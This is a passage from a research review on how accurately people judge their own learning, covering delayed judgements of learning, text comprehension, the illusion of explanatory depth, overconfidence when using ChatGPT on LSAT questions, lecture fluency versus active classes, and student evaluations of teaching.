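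*Judgments of Learning at Delays* (Weaver and Kelemen, 1997) suggested that changes in how people use the scale contribute very little to the improvement in accuracy. People mostly use the middle of the scale when judging immediately, whereas more than half of delayed judgements fall at the ends. *Assessing Metacognitive Illusions* (Yeager, 2019) compared the long-term-memory account with a different rival, in which delay makes retrieval more fluent. The results mostly favoured the long-term-memory account, although fluency seemed to matter during study. Both main explanations assume that people try to recall the answer when they judge, so both can be partly right.

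### How asking for a judgement affects memory

Making a delayed judgement generally helps memory less than taking an ordinary practice test, which suggests that people don't always test themselves fully when they judge. Tauber, Dunlosky and Rawson (2015), in *The Influence of Retrieval Practice Versus Delayed Judgments of Learning on Memory*, found that practice tests improved recall after a longer interval, but delayed judgements did not. People also spent less time judging than retrieving. The researchers concluded that people often stop searching before they find the answer, because a vague sense of knowing or not knowing it is enough to give a rating.

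Tekin and Roediger (2021), in *The effect of delayed judgments of learning on retention*, found a smaller difference. In their first experiment, students recalled 44 percent of word pairs after two days if they had restudied them, 50 percent if they had judged their learning with the answer hidden, and 52 percent if they had practised recalling them. None of these differences was statistically reliable. In a second experiment, 53 students each used all three methods on different pairs. Compared with restudy, judging improved recall by 0.63 standard deviations and recall practice improved it by 0.92, which was reliably more. The students also saw the full pair for two seconds after each judgement or recall attempt, which may have contributed to both benefits.

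For some pairs in the second experiment, the researchers asked the students whether they had remembered the missing word while judging, and they said yes half the time. Two days later, the students recalled 71 percent of the words they said they had remembered and 34 percent of the others. These figures do not isolate the effect of retrieval, because easier words are more likely to come to mind on both occasions. In another condition, the students had to type the missing word after judging. They took slightly longer to judge, 3.65 seconds rather than 3.33, which suggests that they searched their memory more thoroughly when they knew they would have to answer.

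Tekin and Roediger report that Rhodes and Tauber's meta-analysis also compared later recall. Delayed judgements raised it by 0.03 standard deviations over immediate ones when the answer was hidden, and by 0.70 when it was visible. Showing the answer gives people a second chance to study, but makes their judgements less accurate than hiding it does. People who judge with the answer hidden can still get that second chance if they see the answer afterwards.

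Immediate judgements can also affect memory, so they are not a neutral comparison. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* (2025) pooled 175 experiments with 15,079 adults and found that asking for these judgements improved memory by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The improvement was 0.44 for related word pairs, but memory for unrelated pairs became slightly worse (−0.09). The true average may be smaller, because the results showed signs of publication bias towards positive findings. Researchers who want to know how well a lesson works without any rating should therefore include some learners who are not asked for one.

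The evidence for longer texts is less encouraging. Hausman and Kubik (2023), in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, gave 210 adults a text about minerals in five sections of about 100 words. After reading all of it, some rated their confidence about 12 terms without seeing the text, and some of these raters were first told to recall the text silently. A week later, neither group of raters understood the text better than people who had only read it. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Silent recall may have failed because people did not try hard enough or could not remember much.

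### When to ask, and what to hide

When learners judge how well they know something, the timing of the question and whether they can see the answer probably matter more than the wording of the scale. These experiments did not compare the effects of wording and delay. But in Dunlosky and Nelson's experiments, people's predictions of which words they would recall were much more accurate after a delay, even though the question and scale stayed the same.

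A chatbot that asks "Did that make sense?" below its explanation of the Moon's phases is asking too early, while the user can still see the answer. It could instead turn to another subject for a few minutes, hide the explanation and ask how confident the user is that they could explain the phases. Asking the user to explain them would be better still, because people can rate their confidence without properly searching their memory. The attempt would show what the user can recall at that point and would also be retrieval practice.

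People often neglect forgetting, so even a well-timed judgement can be wrong about what they will remember over the following week. Most of the evidence also comes from word pairs, which have one short answer that a person either recalls or does not. An explanation has several connected parts, and someone can remember many of its words without understanding how the parts fit together.

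## Judging whether one has understood an explanation

Psychologists use the term "metacomprehension" for people's judgements of whether they have understood a text. Research on it is closer than the word-pair experiments to what happens when someone reads a chatbot's answer.

### How well readers predict their scores

In the standard experiment, which dates from the mid-1980s, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a comprehension test about each one, and then take the tests. Researchers correlate each person's predictions with their scores across the texts, usually using gamma. *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) pooled such experiments and found an average correlation of 0.24. Earlier reviews, going back to 1995, had put the figure between 0.20 and 0.30. People predict their memory for word pairs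 more accurately, with a correlation of 0.42 even when they make the predictions immediately after studying each pair.

A gamma of 0.24 means that, excluding ties, a reader gave the higher prediction to the text they understood better in 62 percent of comparisons. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The figure is even less useful for predicting a single score. If 0.24 is treated as an ordinary correlation, a reader's predictions account for 0.24², or about 6 percent, of the variation in their scores from text to text. Suppose a reader's scores typically fall 15 points above or below their own average. Someone who guessed that average every time would typically be wrong by 15 points. Making the best possible use of the reader's predictions would reduce the error to

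15 × √(1 − 0.24²) ≈ 14.6 points.

The correlation may be weak partly because short tests measure comprehension imprecisely. It also doesn't measure how confident readers are overall. Readers often overestimate how well they have understood a text, but they sometimes underestimate it.

### What readers judge and what the test asks

According to a theory Walter Kintsch set out in 1998, readers represent a text in memory at three levels at once. They retain some of the wording, take in the individual statements and the links between them, and combine these with what they already know to form a situation model, a picture of what the text describes. In the Moon example, "lit half" belongs to the wording, and "the Sun always lights half of the Moon" is a statement. The situation model is the arrangement of the Sun, Earth and Moon in space, which a reader needs to work out how the Earth looks from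 the Moon.

Comprehension tests that ask for inferences depend mainly on the situation model, but readers often judge their understanding by other cues. Some cues, such as interest in the topic or familiarity with it, exist before reading begins. Ease of reading and how much a person can recall are usually better guides, because they at least reflect what happened during reading. But someone can read every sentence easily without connecting them. In a 2010 study by Keith Thiede and colleagues, most readers said they had based their predictions on how much of the text they could recall.

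This may be because many readers think that understanding a text means remembering it. In a 2019 experiment by Thomas Griffin and colleagues, one group expected questions about details and practised on examples. A second group expected questions that required inferences and practised on those. A third knew only that there would be tests. Everyone then took both kinds of test. The first and third groups' predictions matched their scores on the memory test better than their scores on the inference test, while the second group's predictions matched their inference scores better. Readers with no special instructions were therefore judging their memory for details.

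Effort can also mislead people about how well they have understood a text. In a 2017 study, some participants made a drawing after each passage. Participants judged their comprehension to be lower when they reported more effort, although effort hardly predicted comprehension. The quality of the drawings predicted it well, and those who drew also based their judgements on that quality.

### Making the judgements more accurate

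Thiede and colleagues developed the best-known method for making these judgments more accurate in 2003. One group read a whole set of texts, then saw each title again and listed a few keywords that captured the essence of the text. Other groups listed keywords immediately after each text or not at all. Everyone then predicted their scores and took the tests. The group that had waited to list keywords made more accurate predictions. Later experiments found the same when people wrote short summaries after a delay.

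Both the delay and the writing are necessary. In 2005, Thiede and colleagues found no improvement when people only waited before predicting, thought about the text after a delay, or read keywords supplied by someone else. This differs from results for word pairs, where seeing the first word after a delay is usually enough to make people try to recall the second. Seeing a text's title does not prompt readers to reconstruct the explanation in the same way.

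The delay probably helps because memory for wording and individual statements fades faster than the situation model. A reader who summarises a text straight away can use remembered phrases, but one who reads several other texts first has to rely on what they understood. Researchers who analysed such summaries in 2008 found that people who wrote immediately had often based their predictions on how well they could reproduce details, while those who wrote later more often used how well they could give the gist. In Thiede's 2010 study, most people in every group said they had judged by how much they could recall, but this led to accurate predictions only in the group that wrote summaries after a delay.

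Methods meant to direct readers to their situation model raised the average correlation from 0.14 to 0.41 across 26 comparisons with students who received no special help. The share of text pairs in the right order thus rose from 57 to about 70 percent. The starting correlation is lower than 0.24, perhaps because all of these studies used questions that required inferences. Correcting for missing studies with weak results reduces the improvement only from 0.46 to 0.41 standard deviations.

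| Method | Effect on accuracy of predictions | Effect on comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting inference questions, with examples | Large | Small to medium, borderline |
| Completing a diagram after a delay | Medium to large | None reliable |
| Writing a summary after a delay | Medium | None reliable |
| Drawing a map of the concepts while reading | Medium, borderline | Medium to large |
| Listing keywords after a delay | Small to medium | None reliable |
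| Reading the text twice | Small to medium | None reliable |
| Explaining the text to oneself while reading | None reliable | None reliable |

The differences in accuracy between the methods were not statistically reliable, so their order in the table is tentative. Telling readers what the test will ask is the easiest method to use, since it needs no delay and little extra work. Griffin and colleagues found that it helped even when readers learned about the test after they had finished reading. By then it was too late to change how they read the text, so the information could only affect which cues they used to judge their understanding.

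Only two studies tested self-explanation on its own, and one found a clear benefit while the other found a small disadvantage. Explaining a text while reading it for the first time may be too much for some people, since self-explanation consistently improved accuracy in studies where people did it while rereading. Writing after a delay helps younger learners less. For keywords, summaries and diagrams combined, the improvement was 0.31 standard deviations among school pupils and 0.62 among university students.

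As the table shows, a method can improve readers' judgements of their comprehension without improving their comprehension. It may still help them learn if they use the better judgements to decide what to reread. Asking readers to judge their understanding does little to improve it. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) found that in most cases students who judged their understanding of a text learned no more than students who only read it, because they did not try to recall what the test would cover on their own. When students were told to recall the information before judging, they learned much more. Hausman and Kubik found no benefit from silent recall a week later, so telling students to recall may not be enough to produce a useful attempt.

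### The illusion of explanatory depth

People misjudge their understanding of things they have lived with for years, as well as of texts they have just read, as in the studies above. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. People often discover this only when they try to explain how something works.

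*Understanding, fast and shallow* and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (2011) describe the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale by studying examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal account of how the thing works and rated their understanding again. They were then asked a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, and gave another rating. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated both how well they had understood the device before reading it and how well they understood it now.

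People rated their own understanding lower after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil warned some people at the start that they would be tested, which reduced the drop but did not remove it. Other researchers have found the drop repeatedly. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three studies with 607 people, and *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports it for political policies.

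The average drop in people's ratings of their own understanding after they try to explain something can be modest. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and rate all six again. Their test statistic implies that ratings of the explained device fell by about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes, so many people probably kept the same rating or raised it.

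Rozenblit and Keil found that the illusion was much weaker for facts, such as capital cities, and for the plots of films. It was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta. They concluded that the illusion was more than general overconfidence. One likely reason for the differences is that people can easily check whether they know a capital by trying to recall its name. People have also cooked pasta many times and seen the result, whereas few have ever had to explain how a zipper works.

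People are also prone to two mistakes about devices, which Rozenblit and Keil identified. They can see some of the parts and overlook the hidden ones, and they can mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. The second mistake is easy to make in English. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works.

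Some of the illusion of explanatory depth may come from how the question is worded. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate their understanding of devices, then explain a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students got the original instructions, and others were asked specifically how well they understood each device's physical and mechanical workings. The more specific question made the drop in ratings after explaining smaller by 0.60 standard deviations. It eliminated the drop for the pump but only reduced it for the zipper. The students given the original instructions had probably been thinking about what the devices do, and then had to explain how they work.

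People can overestimate their understanding even when the question spells out what understanding means. In their second and third experiments, Meyers and colleagues first told people that "understanding" meant being able to describe each step and how it causes the next. Ratings still fell after people tried to explain something. The experiments also included a comparison group that explained nothing, which matters because first ratings on many scales tend to be higher than later ones, even if nothing happens in between.

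Meyers and colleagues found that after trying to explain a zipper, people also lowered their ratings of how well they understood other things, such as how snow forms. This is harder to reconcile with the usual account, in which explaining a device shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it, because they had discovered no gaps in their knowledge of snow. They may have felt less knowledgeable in general, or adopted a stricter idea of what counts as understanding. The rating people give after explaining something is therefore not a pure measure of what they know about it.

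*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* extends this work to six experiments and reports the illusion for familiar film plots as well. The contrast between mechanisms and other kinds of knowledge is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2002.

The drop is also a difference between two ratings, so it does not measure bias. Someone whose rating falls from five to four may still be overestimating what they know, or may now be underestimating it. A researcher would have to score the person's explanation to find out. Trying to explain the phases of the Moon could still be a useful warning for the user who typed "that makes sense", even if their new rating was no more accurate than the first.

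### Mistaking available knowledge for one's own

Meyers and colleagues also list easy access to answers as a possible cause of the illusion. Someone with a phone and an internet connection may confuse being able to look up an explanation with knowing it.

In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on how searching the internet affects people's ratings of their own knowledge. In the basic version, some people looked up explanations online for questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered similar questions without using any outside source. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, such as the weather. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. Looking up zippers could not have taught them about the weather, so learning from the search does not explain the higher ratings.

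The basic comparison doesn't show which group's confidence changed. Meyers and colleagues' results suggest that trying to explain a zipper unaided may make people feel less knowledgeable about everything, in which case searching might not raise anyone's confidence. In a set of four experiments that replicated the effect, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) made a fairer comparison, with people who read the same explanations without searching for them. The people who had searched still rated their ability to explain more highly. Something about searching therefore seems to raise these ratings beyond what reading the answer does.

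*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that people may believe they know what they could easily get from a chatbot, and that this belief may grow if they trust the source too much or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. This is plausible, but people using a search engine choose the query, pick a page and find the relevant passage, which may make the answer feel like their own work. A chatbot does most of this for them. The search experiments therefore cannot show whether the effect would occur in a conversation with an AI system, or how large it would be.

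### Judging work done with an AI

Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reported that people using ChatGPT scored higher on logic questions but overestimated their scores by about four points out of 20. Dolan was describing a study by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*.

In their first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each question had a chat window beside it for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and participants had to send the model at least one message per question. They rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right. The study had no unaided group, so the researchers compared the scores with those of 3,543 people who had answered the same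 questions without AI in earlier research and averaged 9.45.

The second study added an unaided group and promised a small payment for accurate estimates.

| Group | Average score (out of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

In the second study, AI raised scores by 3.6 points and people's estimates of their scores by about the same amount, so they were overconfident by nearly four points with or without it. Dolan describes the overestimation in the AI group but does not mention that the unaided group overestimated by as much. The second study does not support the title of Aalto University's own announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first study did suggest that AI made overconfidence worse,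 but only by comparison with the earlier sample, whose members took part under different conditions.

In the second study, the researchers recruited 250 people for each group but analysed 245 with AI and only 207 without, mostly because they excluded people who had finished too quickly. This weakens the comparison, because the unaided people who remained may have been more careful than those in the AI group. It is hard to say how this affected the gap between estimates and scores.

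People were also about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones with and without AI. Fernandes and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The average was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without, where 0.50 is chance. If ties are rare, 0.62 corresponds to a gamma of about 0.24, the same as the average for predictions about texts, although people gave these confidence ratings after answering.

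The two groups may have been overconfident for different reasons. People in the first study thought that GPT-4o would have solved 17.7 of the problems by itself, when it averaged 13.65. In addition, 59 percent described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. For them, an estimate of 16 or 17 was largely a judgement about the AI, which they overrated. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) makes the related point that a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's because part of the competence lies in the system. The novice can then infer less about their own ability from the quality of the work.

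In both studies, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20. They rated their own understanding, so some of them may have overestimated that too.

Dolan also reports that, with AI, low and high scorers overestimated by similar amounts, but the averages from the first study do not support this. The lowest-scoring group got 10.8 questions right and estimated 15.3, while the highest-scoring group got 16 right and estimated 17.7. Weaker performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, and part of it arises whenever estimates are only loosely related to scores. Fernandes and colleagues make a more technical claim, based on a statistical model with one term for general overconfidence and another for how poorly estimates tracked skill. The second term adds nothing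 when it equals 1. It was clearly higher in unaided people (1.78 in the earlier sample and 1.53 in the second study) but close to 1 with AI (1.01 and 1.13). General overconfidence could therefore account for the difference between low and high scorers who used AI. AI had also brought people's scores much closer together, which left less variation in skill for estimates to track.

The size and even the direction of these errors depend on the AI. GPT-4o got about 68 percent of the questions right, but Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports a model that answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. Someone who copied all 20 answers from such a model and estimated that 17 were correct would be underconfident, even though copying the answers would not have improved their logic.

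Nobody in either study took a test afterwards without the AI. The scores measured performance with the AI, and the estimates were judgements of that performance, so the results cannot show whether people learned any logic or believed they had.

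## Felt and measured learning in lectures, videos, text and audio

Unlike the ChatGPT studies, experiments on older ways of teaching usually include an unaided test. Researchers teach the same content in two formats, ask people to rate how much they learned and compare those ratings with their test scores. Most of these tests are given within minutes of the lesson, so they do not measure delayed retention.

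### Fluent and hesitant lecturers

In 2013, Shana Carpenter and three colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which the same instructor used the same script to explain why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly from notes. The students predicted how much they would recall about ten minutes later, then took a test after that delay. Those who saw the fluent version predicted higher recall, but the two groups recalled about the same amount.

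In a second experiment, students watched one of the videos and then studied a written copy of the script. A fluent lecture should shorten study time if it makes people feel that they already know enough, but neither study times nor scores differed reliably between the groups. In both experiments, students rated the fluent instructor as better prepared and more effective.

Results from other lectures are less consistent. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors* (2016), Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues filmed one instructor giving a 22-minute lecture either confidently or in a hesitant, disengaged way. Students predicted their scores and took a multiple-choice test immediately, after ten minutes or after 24 hours. They rated the confident instructor more highly but did not predict higher scores overall, and neither version consistently led to better scores.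 The 24-hour test makes this one of the few lecture experiments to measure delayed retention.

Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found the original pattern again. But Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, report that fluency can affect test scores as well as students' predictions. This is plausible, since students may stop listening to a lecturer who keeps losing track of what they are saying. A lecturer's fluency is therefore an unreliable sign of how much students have learned, though it may provide some information.

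### Polished lectures and active classes

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared lectures with active classes among 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly split the students between two rooms for two consecutive 90-minute classes. One room had a lecture on static equilibrium (the forces on objects at rest) and the other an active class on the same topic. For the next class, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods but kept their instructors, so every student experienced both methods and both instructors taught both ways.

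Both classes used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems as fluently as possible while the students filled in the answers on their handouts. In the active class, the students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and helping. They then saw the same solution. The instructor still spent about half of the active class giving short explanations. The main difference was whether students attempted a problem before seeing how to solve it.

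At the end of each class, the students rated four statements from 1 to 5, including "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", and then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. One of the researchers had written the test from a list of learning objectives, without seeing the slides or handouts, and the instructors did not see the test.

Students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after active classes than after lectures, but their test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher. In a normal distribution, a gain of that size moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 68th percentile. The pattern was similar for both topics. Measuring felt learning with only the statement about learning a great deal gave nearly the same result as combining all four statements.

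The students took the test right after the survey, in the same class period, so the experiment shows a gap between felt learning and immediate unaided performance, not between felt learning and delayed retention. In The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, Deslauriers says of people who hear a superstar lecturer that "an hour later, they're not going to remember it", but the researchers did not test anyone an hour later. Research on retrieval practice gives some reason to expect the advantage of active classes to last, because those students had to work out answers for themselves, but this experiment can't confirm it.

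### Why the active classes felt worse

Deslauriers and colleagues propose three causes for the gap between felt and measured learning. Fluent lectures make students feel that they are learning more than they are, beginners are poor judges of their own progress, and students who are new to active classes take their struggle as a sign that the class isn't working. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that this effort "can be misinterpreted as a sign of poor learning".

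The researchers found some support for each explanation. Students who agreed that the instructor was effective at teaching reported felt learning about half a standard deviation higher. In interviews, students took "effective" to mean mainly clear, organised and smooth. After the researchers controlled for this rating, the type of class no longer predicted felt learning. This fits the fluency explanation, but both ratings came from one survey, and a student who enjoyed the class might have rated everything on it highly.

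In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 described the active classes as disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture easier to follow and more enjoyable. Felt learning matched test scores less closely among students who started the course with a weaker grasp of mechanics, although this result was only moderately significant.

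Deslauriers and colleagues also tried telling students about the effect. Near the start of another physics course with active classes, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on the evidence for active learning and on how fluency can mislead people about what they have learned. At the end of the semester, more than 65 percent of the students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had improved significantly, and 75 percent said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it. There was no comparison class without the talk, so a semester of experience may have changed their minds anyway. The survey also covered only attitudes to the method. It did not test whether students had become better at judging how much they had learned in a particular class, an improvement the feedback experiments with word lists had mostly failed to produce.

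### An active class that also felt better

Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used a very similar design and got a different result. In their study, 146 second-year medical students in Houston attended one lecture and one active session of 50 minutes each, on high blood pressure and on reading electrocardiograms. Both formats used the same slides, cases and multiple-choice questions. In the lecture, the instructor talked through the answer options. In the active session, teams of four to six students discussed each question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer.

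The researchers adapted the Harvard survey and, as at Harvard, followed it immediately with a 12-question test. Active sessions raised both test scores (by 0.27 standard deviations) and felt learning (by 0.56).

Felt and measured learning agreed less well for the stronger students. Among those in the upper half of the class by first-year grades, active sessions raised felt learning by 0.48 standard deviations but scores by only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the lower half, the same statistical models imply gains of about 0.64 in felt learning and 0.48 in scores.

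Several differences could explain why the medical students liked the active format and the physics students did not. The medical students had done a lot of team-based learning in their first year. They also could be stuck for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, whereas the Harvard physics students had to work through whole problems. The Harvard lecturers were trying to be as fluent as possible, which may have set a higher standard for the active class. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time.

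In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to one of two statistics workshops. In the active workshop, students took part in a short experiment and analysed their own data, while students in the other workshop only heard about the experiment and analysed ready-made data. Among the 39 students who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, those in the active workshop had more knowledge and confidence, but did not give better evaluations or report higher satisfaction. Students can apparently feel that they have learned more without liking the class more.

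*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 77 percent of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 percent in classes with a lot of it. The survey was not a randomised experiment, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which classes taught more. As the paper's title suggests, part of the negative reaction may depend on how well instructors run the activities.

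### Watching someone else do it

Many people try to learn practical skills by watching videos. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports a survey of 500 people in which 69 percent relied on watching others more than on any other aid when learning a skill, and 72 percent thought it the most effective. Kardas and O'Brien then tested whether watching a skill repeatedly makes people better at it or only more confident.

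In the first experiment, 1,003 people imagined having one attempt at pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Those who had watched a five-second video of the trick one time rated their chance of success at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, and those who had watched it 20 times rated it at 3.9. Other participants read instructions for either five seconds or a minute, and the extra time hardly changed their ratings. Something about watching the action, beyond the extra time spent with the information, therefore seems to have raised viewers' confidence.

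Nobody attempted the tablecloth trick, but in the next three experiments people had to perform the skill they had watched. After watching a dart hit the bull's-eye once, people expected to score 34 points with a single throw. After 20 viewings they expected 44. Others who watched the same clips and then threw a dart averaged 27 points after one viewing and 21 after 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

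In the moonwalk experiment, people predicted how strangers would rate their attempt at the dance, then performed it. Those who had watched a dancer 20 times expected 4.5 out of 10, while those who had watched once expected 3.2. The strangers rated the first group 3.3 and the second 3.6. In a computer game that required tracing a maze with reversed controls, repeated watching raised predicted scores from 56 to 68 percent, but actual scores were 48 and 49 percent.

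People who watched only once judged their own ability at darts and moonwalking fairly accurately, so the error grew with repeated viewing. Kardas and O'Brien argue that viewers learn what the steps are and mistake this for knowing how to do them. In their last experiment, people who watched juggling and then held the pins became less optimistic about how much they had improved.

Watching may still make later practice more productive, but the experiments did not test this, because every performance came straight after watching, with no chance to practise. The clips in these three experiments also lasted only three to eight seconds and showed one performance over and over, so the results apply less directly to a tutorial that explains common mistakes. The illusion is also more likely with physical skills, because a viewer cannot see balance or grip, whereas someone could in principle learn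 everything they need about the phases of the Moon from a video.

### Paper, screens and pictures

Rakefet Ackerman and Morris Goldsmith compared reading on paper and on screen in 2011. Students read texts of 1,000 to 1,200 words and predicted their scores on a multiple-choice test that followed in the same session. Students scored similarly on paper and on screen when everyone had the same amount of time to study. When students chose how long to study, those who read on screen scored lower. They also predicted their scores less accurately and managed their study time less consistently. The researchers concluded that reading on screen mainly affected how well people monitored their learning and had little effect on their ability to take in the text.

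Pictures can raise felt learning whether or not they help. In experiments published by Michael Serra and John Dunlosky in 2010, students who read a text with useful diagrams rated their learning higher than students who read the text alone, and they did learn more. A third group read the text with pictures that did not improve their scores, but rated their learning as highly as the group with useful diagrams, probably because people believe that illustrated texts are easier to learn from. All the students were tested in the same session as the reading. Eugene Paik and Gregory Schraw proposed in 2013 that animation similarly makes an explanation look easier to follow, so learners put in less effort.

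### Audio, including AI-generated podcasts

Audio may be worse for study because listeners cannot easily go back over a difficult sentence. In a 2010 experiment by David Daniel and William Woody, students either read an article or listened to it as a podcast. On a quiz two days later, the readers scored 81 percent and the listeners 59 percent. The difference is large, but it comes from a single class.

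*Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension* (Johal, 2026), an undergraduate honours project at the University of California, Riverside, compared text and audio summaries. Johal randomly assigned business students to read a summary by ChatGPT, listen to a podcast-style summary from Google's NotebookLM, or read a summary based on expert-written material. The summaries covered the same topic at roughly the same length. The students took one quiz immediately afterwards and another about four hours later, and 101 completed both.

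| Summary | Students | First quiz | After about four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 41 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| AI podcast | 28 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Human-written text | 32 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

(Average quiz scores. The later scores are the first scores plus the average change in each group.)

The groups' scores on the first quiz did not differ reliably. The AI text group then improved significantly more than the human-written text group, but it had started from the lowest score and finished with about the same score as the podcast group. Average scores also rose over four hours without further study, which is a reason to be cautious about the second quiz. Johal found that some of its questions were probably easier than those on the first quiz, and taking the first quiz may also have helped.

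Students with higher confidence tended to have higher scores in all three groups, so they had some idea of how well they had understood. Confidence was less closely related to later scores in the two AI groups than in the human-written group. Johal treats this difference as exploratory, and it could be noise because each group had only about 30 or 40 students. Four hours is also too short an interval to count as delayed retention. The project is a useful pilot but too limited to show whether AI-generated audio makes people overconfident.

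### Do student evaluations track learning?

Universities collect student evaluations of teaching on a huge scale, usually in the last few weeks of a course. The forms ask about much more than felt learning, including organisation, fairness and enthusiasm. Administrators still use them to decide on hiring and promotion, assuming that students learn more from teachers they rate highly.

The best way to check this assumption is with a course that has many sections, each with its own instructor, and a shared final exam. If the assumption is right, sections that rate their instructor more highly should also do better on the exam. Cohen (1981), in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, pooled 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between instructor ratings and exam results. Cohen took this as strong support for using the ratings, and defenders of student evaluations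 have cited the paper ever since.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that the correlation between student ratings of teaching and learning is a product of small studies. With only a handful of sections, chance can produce a very large correlation in either direction. Two 1953 studies of introductory psychology courses had five sections each. One found a correlation of about 0.90 and the other found −0.80. A small study needs a very large correlation to reach significance, and journals are more likely to publish significant results.

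When Uttl and colleagues adjusted Cohen's own data for this problem, the correlation fell to 0.27. They found no significant relationship in their new analysis of all the available studies. Dennis Clayson had found the same pattern in an earlier review, where the average correlation was 0.33 when every study counted equally and 0.13 when larger studies counted for more. A correlation of 0.13 would mean that ratings account for less than 2 percent of the variation in exam results between sections.

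The case against a strong relationship looks convincing because it rests on the larger and more reliable studies. It is harder to say whether there is a weak one. Both sides also rely on exams given at the end of the same course, and students who do well on those exams may still be badly prepared for the next course.

### What happens in later courses

Carrell and West (2010) followed students for longer in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*. They used the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns them to professors in its required courses. Everyone in introductory calculus has the same syllabus and exams, and the professors divide the marking by question, so a lenient professor can't raise only their own students' grades. All students must then take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, whatever their major.

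Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse each calculus professor's students did than their backgrounds would predict, both in calculus and in the later courses that build on it. They compared these two value-added estimates with the professor's average student ratings, including ratings of how effectively the instructor had helped the student learn.

Professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but worse in later courses, with a correlation of −0.31. All six evaluation questions that Carrell and West present showed this reversal, although three of the six negative results were only borderline significant. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in ratings and seventh in calculus results.

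Students of senior professors also did worse in calculus but better in later courses than students of junior lecturers. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced teachers may keep closely to the exam, which every professor sees in advance, while more experienced ones spend more time on the underlying ideas. Students might also have developed different study habits. Results in later courses therefore reflect more than how much calculus students remembered, including how well they could use it in new subjects.

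The effects were small for any one student. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised scores by about 0.05 standard deviations, whether in calculus or in later courses. The reversal is also less certain than the rankings suggest. Professors who ranked high for calculus results tended to rank low for later results (a correlation of −0.68), but Carrell and West's direct estimate of the covariance between the two effects, though negative, was not statistically significant.

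The table sets the main comparisons side by side, with the interval before each test.

| Format | Felt learning | Measured learning | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
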